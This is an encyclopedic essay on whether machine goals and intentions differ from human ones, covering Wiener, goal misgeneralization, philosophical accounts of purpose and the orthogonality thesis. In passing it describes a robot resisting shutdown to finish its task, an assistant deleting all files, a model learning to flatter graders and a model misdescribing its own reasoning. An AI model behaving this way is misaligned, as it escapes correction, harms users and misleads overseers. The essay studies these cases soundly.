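# The goals and intentions of machines compared with those of humans

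## What goals and intentions are, and what it would mean for a machine's to differ

People debating artificial intelligence often use "robot" to mean any machine that acts on its surroundings without step-by-step human direction. This includes programs that book flights or edit files, as well as machines with bodies, such as a vacuum cleaner that maps the living room. Some people have long claimed that the goals of such machines are, or will become, unlike those of the people who build and use them. Whether this is true depends on what a goal is, whether machines have any, and what would count as a difference.

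One of the earliest warnings came from Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what its maker has put in. He described a bottle factory programmed only to maximize output, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns from war games when to push the button in a real war. If the rules for winning the game do not match what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the country. Wiener concluded that people who start a machine too fast for them to stop need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they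 want, and not "a colorful imitation of it".

This warning applies even to a machine that wants nothing for itself. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner asked, but the owner asked for the wrong thing. Wiener added in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964) that people usually correct such mistakes through feedback, by comparing their progress with what they expected and turning back if they dislike what they see. They can't do this if nobody can inspect the machine until it has finished. Wiener expected learning machines to find strategies their makers had not foreseen. Later researchers also worried that learning could leave a machine with a goal nobody had put into it.

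### Goals, intentions and utility functions

A goal is a state of affairs that a system adjusts its behaviour to bring about. A woman walking to the station has the goal of catching her train, so she takes another street if one is closed and runs if she is late. A thermostat has, in the same thin sense, the goal of a room at 20 degrees, and it switches the heating on when the room cools. A stone rolling downhill has no such goal, because it does nothing to get round a ledge that stops it. Wiener and two colleagues proposed in 1943 that purpose amounts to feedback of this kind.

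Adjustment comes in degrees. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, puts a thermostat, a chess engine and a human being on a single scale. The chess engine plans many moves ahead towards checkmate, and the human being chooses goals, revises them and may pursue them for decades. To show how low the thermostat sits, Levine imagines wiring its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. The thermostat would then respond to a cold room by cooling it further, and would keep doing so as the temperature fell, whereas the woman on her way to the station would have noticed that something was wrong.

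Psychologists tend to require more than adjustment. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) defines goals as mental representations of desired future states. By that definition the traveller has a goal, since she has her train in mind, and the thermostat almost certainly has none. The thin definition is popular in work on machines because an observer can apply it without determining what goes on inside them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the system performs the matching task well, and requires neither an inner representation nor a desire. A goal also need not be precise. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people often pursue vague goals, and that observers sometimes infer from conduct a goal that nobody put into words.

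Some goals serve others. A student takes an evening job for the wages, wants the wages to pay for medical school, and may want to be a doctor for no further reason. Becoming a doctor is then her final goal, sought for its own sake, and the wages are an instrumental goal, sought because they help with something else. In an example from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), a robot whose final goal is to fetch coffee has to acquire beans, operate the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee arrives.

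An intention adds commitment. A man may want to paint the fence on Saturday and also want to spend Saturday at the beach. Once he decides to paint the fence, he has an intention, and the question is settled unless something new comes up. In the best-known theory of intention, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which people fill in as they go. The man must still work out when to buy paint, and he turns down an invitation to lunch because he plans to be painting. An intention can also differ from a person's strongest desire. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defines intention as "choice with commitment" and gives exercise as something people intend to do without wanting to. A delivery robot might fix its route in the morning, refuse jobs that clash with it and check its progress against the plan.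 It would then do several of the things that people do when they have an intention, though philosophers dispute whether that is enough for the robot to have one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intention for the future (the fence on Saturday), the intention with which someone acts, and doing something intentionally. Ward and colleagues propose a test for the second. An agent intended to cause an outcome by its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Alice waters her plants with the intention of making them grow, because she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still burn the garage if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so destroying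 the car was a side effect, even though he foresaw it. The coffee robot passes the test for getting the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were already there. The test is easy to apply to machines because it does not require consciousness or commitment over time, but for the same reason a machine can pass it without settling the larger dispute. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that no theory of intention for AI systems is generally accepted.

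Economists and AI researchers often express goals as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose a café customer's numbers are 1 for coffee, 0.6 for tea and 0 for nothing. If she can have either a guaranteed tea or a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of coffee and a 30 per cent chance of nothing, she gambles, because the gamble's average utility is 0.7. If the chance of coffee drops to 50 per cent, she takes the tea. The designer of a cleaning robot might write +1 for each clean square metre and −50 for a broken vase. That robot would clean two extra square metres around the vase only if the risk of breaking it were below 4 per cent.

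A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Levine sets out, gives the conditions under which such numbers exist. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles, its preferences must not run in a circle, and they must not flip abruptly when probabilities change slightly. Mixing both gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, must not change which one the agent prefers. If all these conditions hold, there is a utility function whose average is higher for one gamble than for another exactly when the agent prefers the first. Only the scale and the zero point are arbitrary, so 20, 16 and 10 would describe the café customer just as well. The theorem is about choices and does not show that anybody carries numbers in their head. An agent that breaks the conditions, as people often do, has no such function.

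### How a machine comes by an objective

The oldest way to give a machine a goal is for a programmer to write it in. The simplest game-playing machines that Wiener described gave fixed numerical weights to things like pieces won or lost and the mobility of the pieces, then chose the move with the highest total. Anyone who could read the program could see what the machine was aiming at.

Machines can also learn from a training signal, which is a score that drives adjustments to the system. Wiener's essay describes an early case, a draughts program that paused from time to time to calculate which weights would have best fitted the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, it could beat its programmer. People still defined winning, and the program learned only what a promising position looks like. Modern reinforcement learning leaves much more to the training process. The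 system tries an action, a reward function returns a number, and the training procedure changes the system's internal settings so that actions with higher numbers become more likely. The developers stop after many rounds. The resulting network has certain tendencies, but usually no line of code states its objective.

The newest way to give a machine a goal is to instruct it in ordinary language. Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a vast body of human writing. They then train it to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences and, in recent years, as Levine notes, to have a particular character and to solve mathematics and coding tasks that a computer can check. After this training, a user types a request, which becomes the model's objective for the next few minutes or hours. This last step can go wrong in many ways. OpenAI's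 *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop", and the assistant deletes all the files.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a study of legal liability for AI agents, traces an agent's goals to a mix of six sources: the training text, the examples and rewards of alignment training, the rewards for checkable tasks, the provider's standing instructions, the user's request and the agent's surroundings. It concludes that no human will know or share the agent's precise goals. It seems plausible that no human will know them, but the claim that no human will share them needs more support than a list of sources, because a goal with six sources could still be very close to what the user wanted.

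### The intended goal, the training signal and the pursued goal

Parents who buy a robot to tidy the living room want the toys off the floor and easy to find again. This is the intended goal. The manufacturer trains the robot in thousands of simulated rooms, using a training signal of one point for every toy that ends up in the toy box. The signal already differs a little from the goal, because the robot would earn full points for dismantling a tower of blocks that a child meant to finish the next day. Researchers call this mismatch misspecification.

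Suppose that in every simulated room the toy box stood next to the door. Taking toys to the box and taking them to the door earned identical scores, so training could not distinguish between the two goals. In the family's home the box stands under the window, and every evening the robot stacks the toys neatly by the door. Its pursued goal, the one that best explains what the finished system does across situations, is to put toys by the door. The parents never wanted that, and the training signal would give it no points. By contrast, a robot that drove into the sofa and stayed there would be failing at everything and pursuing no goal. Shah and colleagues make the same distinction, and say a system has a wrong goal only if it remains competent.

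Other writers make similar distinctions. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes the task the designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system does. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats separately the case in which a designer holds the preferences and another agent learns to pursue them. Levine warns that trained systems often do not have reward as their goal, especially outside the conditions of their training.

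Developers acknowledge that both gaps can occur. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in 2026, says that a model may end up with flawed values because the company specified them badly, used a flawed training method, or both. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) likewise acknowledges that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave in unintended ways in new situations.

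### Four senses of "differ"

In the plainest sense, a machine's goals differ from a person's in content, meaning that the machine seeks something else. The parents want the toys in the box, and the robot takes them to the door. But people's goals also differ in content from one another's. The daughter wants her tower left standing, so a robot that served her perfectly would disappoint her parents. Anyone who claims that a machine's goals differ in content therefore has to say whose goals they differ from.

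Goals can also differ in where they come from. Even if the manufacturer fixed the fault and the robot put every toy where the parents want it, the robot would not have taken up tidying for reasons of its own, because a company and a family gave it the job. The origin of a goal can matter a good deal to people. Molinaro and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on goals an AI had written, even though the AI's goals were equally relevant and better worded. The experimenters attributed this to a stronger sense of ownership. Still, people also take goals from parents and employers, and some of those goals become their own.

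AI companies disagree about whether they want anything similar in a machine. OpenAI says benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. It wants the models to follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, in that order of priority. Anthropic also wants its models to accept human oversight, but it hopes Claude will avoid clearly unethical acts because it has internalised good values, not merely because the company approves of avoiding them.

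Goals can also differ in how fixed, consistent and open to revision they are. Molinaro and colleagues describe human goals as layered, constantly changing and partly hidden even from the person who has them. People often leave out objectives that they later recognise as important. The parents may discover what they meant by "tidy" only when they see the tower in pieces, and then change their minds about the whole evening routine. The goal of a robot with a fixed score per toy stays the same. Machas goals can also depart from the human pattern by drifting. The same paper cites studies in which language-model agents move away from their original objective over long exchanges, so a tidying robot that ran on a language model might start with the toys and end up alphabetising the bookshelf.

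The remaining way a machine's goals might differ is in kind, meaning that the robot may not have a goal in the way that people do. Under the thin definition, it has one. Under the psychologists' definition, it has one only if something inside it represents the tidy room as a state to bring about and that something counts as mental. Levine grants that the old objection, that software has no goals and only its operator does, is right for calculators and compilers. He finds it less and less useful for AI agents, because when one of them books the wrong flight, even the operator asks what it was trying to do. This shows that it is natural to describe agents as having goals, but not that the description is literally true. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) endorses the view that whether AI systems have beliefs and similar stable states is largely an empirical matter, since a system trained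 only to reduce its errors might develop such states as a by-product.

Each of these requires different evidence. To study content, researchers can compare a machine's choices with people's and observe how it behaves in environments unlike those it trained in. To study source, they can run experiments that change a system's training and record how its behaviour changes. Tests of structure look for circular preferences, or for goals that shift under pressure or with the wording of a question. Kind is the hardest to study, and the evidence comes from philosophical argument and from attempts to find goals in a system's internal activity. Some researchers doubt that those attempts can succeed. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that neither behaviour nor internal states yield an objective measure of goal-directedness, only a measure of how well some formal model fits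 the system. Good behaviour can mislead researchers even about content. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with the wrong objective may behave helpfully when that serves the objective. Studies of how people attribute intentions to robots are primarily evidence about the people, and are evidence about the robot only if those attributions predict what it does next.

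## Philosophical accounts of what it takes for a machine to have a goal

Wiener's idea that purpose amounts to feedback came out of weapons research. During the Second World War, he and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project did not succeed, but that it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the present state of affairs and an intended one. Wiener and Bigelow then worked with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth to extend the idea beyond gunnery. Their 1943 paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, put amoebas, cats, people and guided weapons into a single classification of behaviour.

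### Purpose as steering by feedback

The classification considers only how an object and its surroundings affect each other, and ignores how the object works inside. Any change in an object relative to its surroundings counts as behaviour. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as it does for a thrown stone or a soaring bird. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted" by an observer as directed at a goal, and random if not. The three men defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, but thought the idea of purpose too useful to give up. They argued that a person picking up a glass of water chooses the purpose of getting it to her mouth, and her muscles follow without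 separate orders.

Rosenblueth and colleagues rejected the view that all machines are purposeful. Designers make a roulette wheel so that its movements have no purpose. A clock is useful, but its hands don't move towards any particular final condition. Someone can aim a gun at a target, but the gun fires just as well at random, so reaching a target is not part of how it works. In contrast, a torpedo that detects a ship and steers towards it will turn when the ship turns, with no further action from the crew. Rosenblueth and colleagues called such a machine "intrinsically purposeful" because steering towards something is part of its own performance, whatever use people have for it.

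The torpedo works by negative feedback, meaning that the remaining error controls its next movement. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of such devices, describes another example, the float valve in a toilet cistern. The float opens the valve as the water falls and closes it as the water rises. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled in this way. They wrote that all purposeful behaviour needs some signal from the goal, but they also classed a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful behaviour without feedback, because the strike is over before the snake could correct it. These two claims are consistent only if the snake's glimpse of the frog before the strike counts as a signal.

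Feedback can also make a machine overcorrect, so that it swings increasingly widely around its target. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass to the mouth.

The last division separates behavior that involves prediction from behavior that doesn't. An amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to, while a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse will be. Hitting a moving target with a stone takes two predictions, one for the target's path and one for the stone's. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that people may differ from other mammals partly because they can handle more predictions at once. On this account, human goals are further along the same scale as a torpedo's. They knew of no difference in kind between machines and organisms, only abilities that one group had and the other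 so far lacked. Their example of something no machine could do was writing a Sanskrit–Mandarin dictionary, which a language model can now attempt.

### Whose purpose is it?

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that the definition is far too broad. Taken literally, it implies that a clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve has a purpose, because the clock has reached a final condition that coincides with another event. It also implies that a roulette wheel with a weight in its rim has a purpose, because the wheel keeps coming to rest in the same place.

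Taylor also doubted that anyone can pick out a machine's goal without tacitly relying on human purposes. The torpedo hits a ship, but it also burns its fuel, makes a noise and destroys itself. Observers single out the hit because they know what navies want from torpedoes. A further difficulty arises when the object sought is absent. A man can search a drawer for matches that are not there, so no signal from the matches can be guiding his hand.

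In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) conceded that the weighted roulette wheel and the compass needle were purposeful, and allowed for passive purposeful behaviour in their classification. But they insisted that an observer must be able to recognise purpose from the act, without speculating about the nature of whatever performs it. In an example quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, a car follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being or a set of sensors and controls was steering.

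*The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) cites another of their examples, in which a weapon could turn out to be organised to kill innocent people, against its designer's intentions. This answers part of Taylor's complaint, because if a machine's goal only reflected what people want from it, nobody could discover that a weapon had a goal its maker would hate. But the observer still has to decide which of the weapon's many effects count as its goal.

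When Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that their critic had never said what he meant by purpose, he replied that behaviour is purposeful when an agent desires something and believes that behaving in this way will help to bring it about. The belief can be tacit. A man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. On this view, a mechanism that steers a car along exactly the same path as a human driver has a purpose only if it too has beliefs and desires.

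Philosophers who preferred a behavioural definition tightened it instead. Tugby describes the two marks of goal-directedness they relied on. Plasticity is reaching the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and persistence is compensating for disturbances along the way. These marks exclude the broken clock, because if somebody nudged it, it would make no adjustment to ensure that it still stopped at midnight. They also explain why burning fuel is not the torpedo's goal, since a torpedo with a fuller tank does nothing to empty it sooner.

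The two marks are less help with goals that a system never reaches. In a case from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, a cat crouches at a mousehole and nothing comes out. Its crouching fits the goal of catching a mouse, but also that of catching a bird. A natural reply is that the cat would have pounced if a mouse had appeared. Tugby finds that the most obvious ways of turning such conditional statements into a definition either run into counterexamples or become empty. Testing such statements is still a rather good way to investigate a system's goals. To find out what their tidying robot was after, the parents in the earlier example could put the toy box under the window instead of by the door.

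### The intentional stance and borrowed purpose

Taylor assumed that a machine either has beliefs and desires or lacks them, however useful it may be to talk as if it had them. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett denied that there is any fact of the matter beyond the usefulness of such talk. In *True Believers* (1981) he described three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. One can calculate the voltages in its circuits, study its program, or assume that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a sensible move. Only the last is practical against a good program, and Dennett called it the intentional stance. He argued that to have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behaviour this stance reliably predicts.

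On this account, not everything has a goal. We can say that a lectern wants to stay where it is, but this predicts nothing that we couldn't already predict from its weight. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy ascribed a goal to something nearly as simple, a thermostat. It has three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or all right) and the goal that the room should be all right. McCarthy agreed that nobody needs this description to understand a thermostat, but he thought it helpful to begin with a case simple enough to check. He compared this to counting 0 and 1 as numbers, even though a person who only ever dealt with no objects or one would have little use for arithmetic.

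Researchers have since built formal measures of goal-directedness on Dennett's idea, and psychologists have run experiments on when people take the intentional stance towards robots. Taking the stance requires a starting guess about the system's goal. The rules of chess supply that guess for a chess program, but it is difficult to make one for a large network whose makers never wrote down its objective.

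John Searle, another American philosopher, attacked McCarthy's thermostat example in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He thought that the study of the mind has to start from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not. The word "Lisbon" on a ticket refers to a city only because people use it that way. Likewise, Searle argued, a computer's symbols stand for cities or chess pieces only because programmers and users take them to. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, as opposed to the original intentionality of a person who is thinking about Lisbon. "Intentionality" here means being about something, which is broader than intending to do something. If Searle is right, the torpedo's goal derives from the navy.

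Dennett answered with a story in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). In it, you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you have yourself frozen inside a robot that must keep you safe for 400 years. Because you can't foresee what it will meet, you build it to find its own energy, make its own plans and strike bargains with other robots. All its purposes come from yours, so by Searle's reasoning they are borrowed. But the biologist Richard Dawkins had described people as survival machines that natural selection built to preserve genes. If an outside origin makes the robot's purposes borrowed, human purposes are borrowed too.

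The story is a good reason to doubt that a purpose is second-hand just because it came from elsewhere. But it weakens Searle's argument less than it seems to, because his argument did not rest on where purposes come from. He thought that brains produce minds through their particular biological powers, and that running a program does not reproduce those powers, whoever or whatever wrote it. Whether he was right is unsettled, and two more recent philosophers, Patrick Butlin and Elena Popa, mostly leave the question aside. They disagree about whether a machine's history can give it a goal.

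### Goals that come from training

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that behaviour counts as action only if it comes from the right sort of learning. For example, a bird might have a visual state that occurs when red pellets are in view, and learn to peck when it is in that state, partly because the state goes with red pellets. The state has then become something like a belief that red pellets are there. A thermostat's behaviour does not count as action, because its manufacturer connected the sensor to the heater and no learning was involved.

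Butlin thinks this test is too easy. AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, passes it. During training, some pattern of activity in AlexNet comes to accompany pictures of pandas, and because of this it comes to produce the answer "panda". Yet AlexNet does not seem to be pursuing anything; it has a function in the way a heart does, without being an agent.

Butlin contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a 2015 system that learned to play Atari video games from the picture on the screen and the score. AlexNet learns by supervised learning, in which the training procedure supplies the correct answers, and its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. DQN learns by reinforcement, so its only feedback is the change in score, and each of its moves affects what it sees next. To play well, it has to learn moves that are worth making only because of what they lead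 to.

The mathematics shows how this happens. DQN keeps an estimate, written Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a player at a fork can take a coin worth 1 point, which ends the round, or pick up a key worth nothing, which opens a door to a treasure worth 10. Let γ be 0.9, let every estimate start at 0 and, for simplicity, let each adjustment go the whole way. When the system first opens the door, its estimate for opening the door rises to 10. The next time it picks up the key, the formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0, so its estimate for the key rises to 9. The coin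 never gets above 1. From then on the system chooses the key over the coin, because of where the key leads.

Butlin argues that this sensitivity to what an output leads to makes a learning system an agent with goals. On this account, a robot programmed with the quickest route through a maze lacks goals because it learned nothing. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best also generally lacks goals, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next. DQN keeps its goals even after engineers switch off its learning, because past learning still explains its moves.

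Butlin's hardest conclusion to accept is that DQN is an agent but a mimic that plays identically would not be. An engineer could make such a mimic by using supervised learning to train a second network to copy DQN's move in every situation. Butlin accepts a similar conclusion about a perfect replica of a person that forms by chance in a swamp, which he says would not immediately be an agent. Dennett would have to attribute the same goal to DQN and its mimic, because the same predictions work for both. Anyone who only wants to predict what a machine will do has little reason to side with Butlin. There is more reason to side with him if the question is whether the machine can succeed or fail by a standard that is not just an observer's, since a history of learning supplies such a standard.

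But Butlin's account uses reward as the standard of success, which has an odd consequence for the tidying robot that stacks toys by the door. The account seems to imply that the robot's goal is still to earn the points it got in training for putting toys in the box, and that it keeps failing in the family's living room, as a frog fails when it snaps at a lead pellet.

### Goals that stay with the designers

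In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), Popa accepts that some AI systems are agents in a minimal sense. They are distinct from their surroundings and act by themselves, according to a goal or norm. But she distinguishes between agents by where their goals come from. An animal's goals are survival and reproduction, even if the animal cannot represent them. An app that monitors its users' mental health works towards improving their health because its designers wanted that. The app may learn on its own to treat a certain phrase as a warning sign and suggest a helpline, but this is a sub-goal that serves the designers' goal.

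Popa's main concern is responsibility. Some philosophers have argued that when a machine learns its behaviour, nobody can fairly be held responsible for what it does. One of their examples is a robot toy that learns to race around the flat and injures a child. Popa replies that the toy's makers set out to entertain children and should have built in the norm that entertainment must not endanger them, so responsibility for the injury lies with people and institutions. *Extended human agency* (Noller, 2024) similarly treats AI as an extension of human agency.

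Popa may well be right about who is responsible for the toy, but that does not settle whose goal the toy was pursuing. A dog may still have wanted to bite even though its owner is responsible for the bite. Her account also treats any direction in a machine's behaviour that nobody intended as a design failure. That is often the right description for assigning blame, but it does not explain why the family's robot always goes to the door.

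Butlin's and Popa's accounts are more alike than their conclusions suggest. Both look to history for the source of a machine's goals, and in practice the reward in Butlin's account is usually a number that an engineer chose. They disagree when that number fails to capture what the engineer wanted. Butlin would find the machine's goal in the reward, which would mean the machine has a goal that differs from a human one, whereas Popa would find it in the engineer's purpose, which would mean the machine merely has a fault.

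### A language model under both accounts

Butlin denies that learning to predict the next word gives a language model goals. During training, the model's prediction of one word has no effect on the text that follows, so the model cannot learn to choose a word for its effect on later text. When people use the model to produce whole paragraphs, each word it writes becomes part of its next input. Planning ahead would then be useful, but training did not favor that ability.

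Reinforcement learning may change this, depending on the kind. Butlin mentions InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI tuned in 2022 on human judgements of its replies, but doesn't say whether it is an agent. He says a language model would need training in which its outputs affect its later inputs, and some way to evaluate sequences of outputs. If each word is an output, InstructGPT seems to qualify, because the model reads every word it has written before choosing the next, and the score covers the whole reply. If the whole reply is a single output, the training looks more like the slot machines, because the model receives a score for each reply and then an unrelated prompt. Butlin treats whole sentences as the outputs of some translation programs, so it is not obvious which he would count as an output here.

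Agents that companies train on long tasks are a clearer case. A coding model runs a command, reads the error message, edits a file and earns a reward if the finished program passes its tests. Opening a file earns no reward itself and, like the key in the game, is useful only as a means, in this case of getting what the file contains. By Butlin's test such a model has goals, but a model that learned only by imitating records of its work has none, however well it writes code. The Chinese company DeepSeek released both kinds of model in January 2025. It trained R1 with reinforcement learning and trained smaller models to imitate text that R1 produced.

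Even when Butlin's account implies that an agent has goals, it leaves out what most users would call the agent's goal. If a traveller asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon, everything the agent does next may be directed at finding it, although no training reward concerned that flight. Butlin says that his account is not meant to describe what it means for a person to have a goal in mind. Similarly, it does not seem to explain how a request becomes the thing an agent works towards.

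Popa's account easily covers the request, since the traveller set the goal and the agent adds only sub-goals, such as comparing two airports. Habits that the rewards instil by accident are harder for her to explain. Suppose human graders slightly preferred flattering replies, and the model learned to flatter. The company did not want flattery and the traveller did not ask for it, so Popa would have to call it a defect, even if the model pursued approval as flexibly and persistently as it looked for flights.

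### What human intention adds

In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook describes current AI systems as neither traditional tools nor full-blown agents, each with its own combination of the properties that bear on agency. The same approach makes sense for intention, because a machine might have some parts of intention and lack others.

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argues that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. The question doesn't apply if the agent answers, "I didn't know I was doing that." In her best-known example, a man is moving a pump handle up and down to pump water, pumping water to fill the tank of a house, and filling the tank to poison the people inside. Each answer to "Why?" gives a wider description of the same movement of his arm.

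Anscombe also thought that people know what they are intentionally doing without watching themselves do it. She imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective records the margarine as butter, the mistake is in the detective's notes.

In Bratman's theory, a person's intentions commit her to a course of action, as the man is committed to painting his fence, and they also have to fit with one another and with her beliefs. Bratman illustrated this with a man who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The machines are linked so that he can hit either target but not both, and he knows it. Trying for both makes sense because it improves his chance of hitting one. He has two goals, one for each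 target, but he doesn't have an intention to match each, because he can't rationally intend to hit both when he knows that is impossible.

Thermostats and torpedoes have none of this, and neither does DQN, which has no plan and simply takes the move with the highest estimate at each moment. Programmers have tried to add the missing parts. In the 1990s, Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed "belief–desire–intention" systems, which keep an explicit record of the plans they have adopted. IVADO (2026), an AI research consortium in Montreal, scheduled a symposium panel on whether deliberation and acting for reasons can be translated into such frameworks or into language-model agents.

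Language-model agents can answer the question "Why?" at any length, but it is less certain that they give the reasons on which they acted. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59, and found that one pathway estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it inaccurately described the school method of carrying the one. People make the same mistake. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers tended to choose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings, and that none of them gave its position as a reason.

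A plan that an agent writes before it acts is closer to the shopper's list. The agent can reread the plan at each step, and the plan affects what it does. If the plan specifies the morning flight and the agent books the evening one, the mistake is in the booking. A written plan also gives the agent a modest form of commitment. A coding agent that has decided to rewrite part of a program may keep a list of tasks, work out the details as it goes and avoid changes that would undo its work. But this commitment depends heavily on the text, and it may disappear entirely if the plan drops out of the text that the model can read. The drift over long conversations that Molinaro and colleagues describe suggests that the original objective can also fade more gradually.

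AI agents differ most from people in how their plans fit together. A woman who intends to be in Lisbon on Friday can't also intend to teach in Leeds that afternoon, because she can't be in both places. The same language model can run in thousands of conversations at once, bargaining for the buyer in one and for the seller in another. To do its job, it needs consistent plans only within each conversation. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, holds that an agent needs some unity of purpose. Whether a language model has it depends partly on whether the agent is the model or the single conversation.

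### Four machines under each account

The game-playing agent in the table is DQN, and the language-model agent is one that has learned by reinforcement on long tasks.

| Account | Thermostat | Torpedo | Game-playing agent | Language-model agent | Could its goals differ from ours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblueth and colleagues: behaviour under feedback | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, when it corrects its course | Yes, in content, as with a weapon that seeks victims its designer did not intend |
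| Taylor: desire and belief | No | No | Only if it has desires and beliefs | Only if it has desires and beliefs | Only if it has desires and beliefs |
| Dennett: the intentional stance | Barely | Yes, a simple one | Yes | Yes, as far as the stance predicts what it does | Yes, in content; differences in kind are matters of degree |
| Searle: original intentionality | Borrowed only | Borrowed only | Borrowed only | Borrowed only | It has none of its own to differ, though its behaviour can still defeat human goals |
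| Butlin: learning what actions lead to | No | No, if it has not learned | Yes | Yes; a model that only predicts or imitates has none | Yes, where the reward departs from what people wanted |
| Popa: human goals | No | No | Minimal agency, with people's goals | Minimal agency, with people's goals | Only in sub-goals; anything else is a fault in the design |
| Anscombe and Bratman: intention, which is more than a goal | No | No | No | In part, within a task | Yes, in structure, since its plans need not fit together across conversations |

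## Theoretical arguments that machine goals will diverge from ours, and the problems that follow

Most people who warn that machine goals will diverge from human ones rely on the thin definition of a goal, which requires only that a machine steer reliably towards some outcome. Their arguments don't depend on whether the machine has desires or whether its purpose really belongs to its makers. For example, a torpedo that turns round and sinks the ship that fired it harms the crew however we answer those questions.

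The most general of these arguments apply to any intelligent agent, however it was built. Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro developed them long before language models existed. Later arguments concern what can go wrong when people specify an objective or train a machine towards one.

### Intelligence and final goals

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that intelligence and final goals are like two axes at right angles, so that an agent's position on one leaves its position on the other free. He called this the orthogonality thesis. His best-known illustration is a machine that is far cleverer than any person and has no final goal except to make as many paperclips as possible. The argument for the thesis runs roughly as follows:

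1. Intelligence is skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends.
2. This skill is useful for almost any end. Someone who knows a great deal about metal and about people can use that knowledge to make paperclips or to make surgical instruments for the poor.
3. More of the skill does not in itself give an agent a new end or take away an old one.
4. Therefore almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

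Most objections are to the third premise. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) relates the thesis to David Hume's view that reason serves the passions and cannot produce them by itself. Bostrom tried not to depend on this view. If someone insists that a truly rational being would care about morality, he can reply that he means skill at planning, and that a machine with enough of that skill would be dangerous whether or not it was rational.

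The orthogonality thesis has exceptions, and Bostrom worded it to allow for them. A very simple machine could not hold a complicated goal such as a fair tax system, and a machine whose final goal was to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version, in which almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment, from a weak version, in which each pairing is possible in at least some environments. It offers counterexamples only to the strong version.

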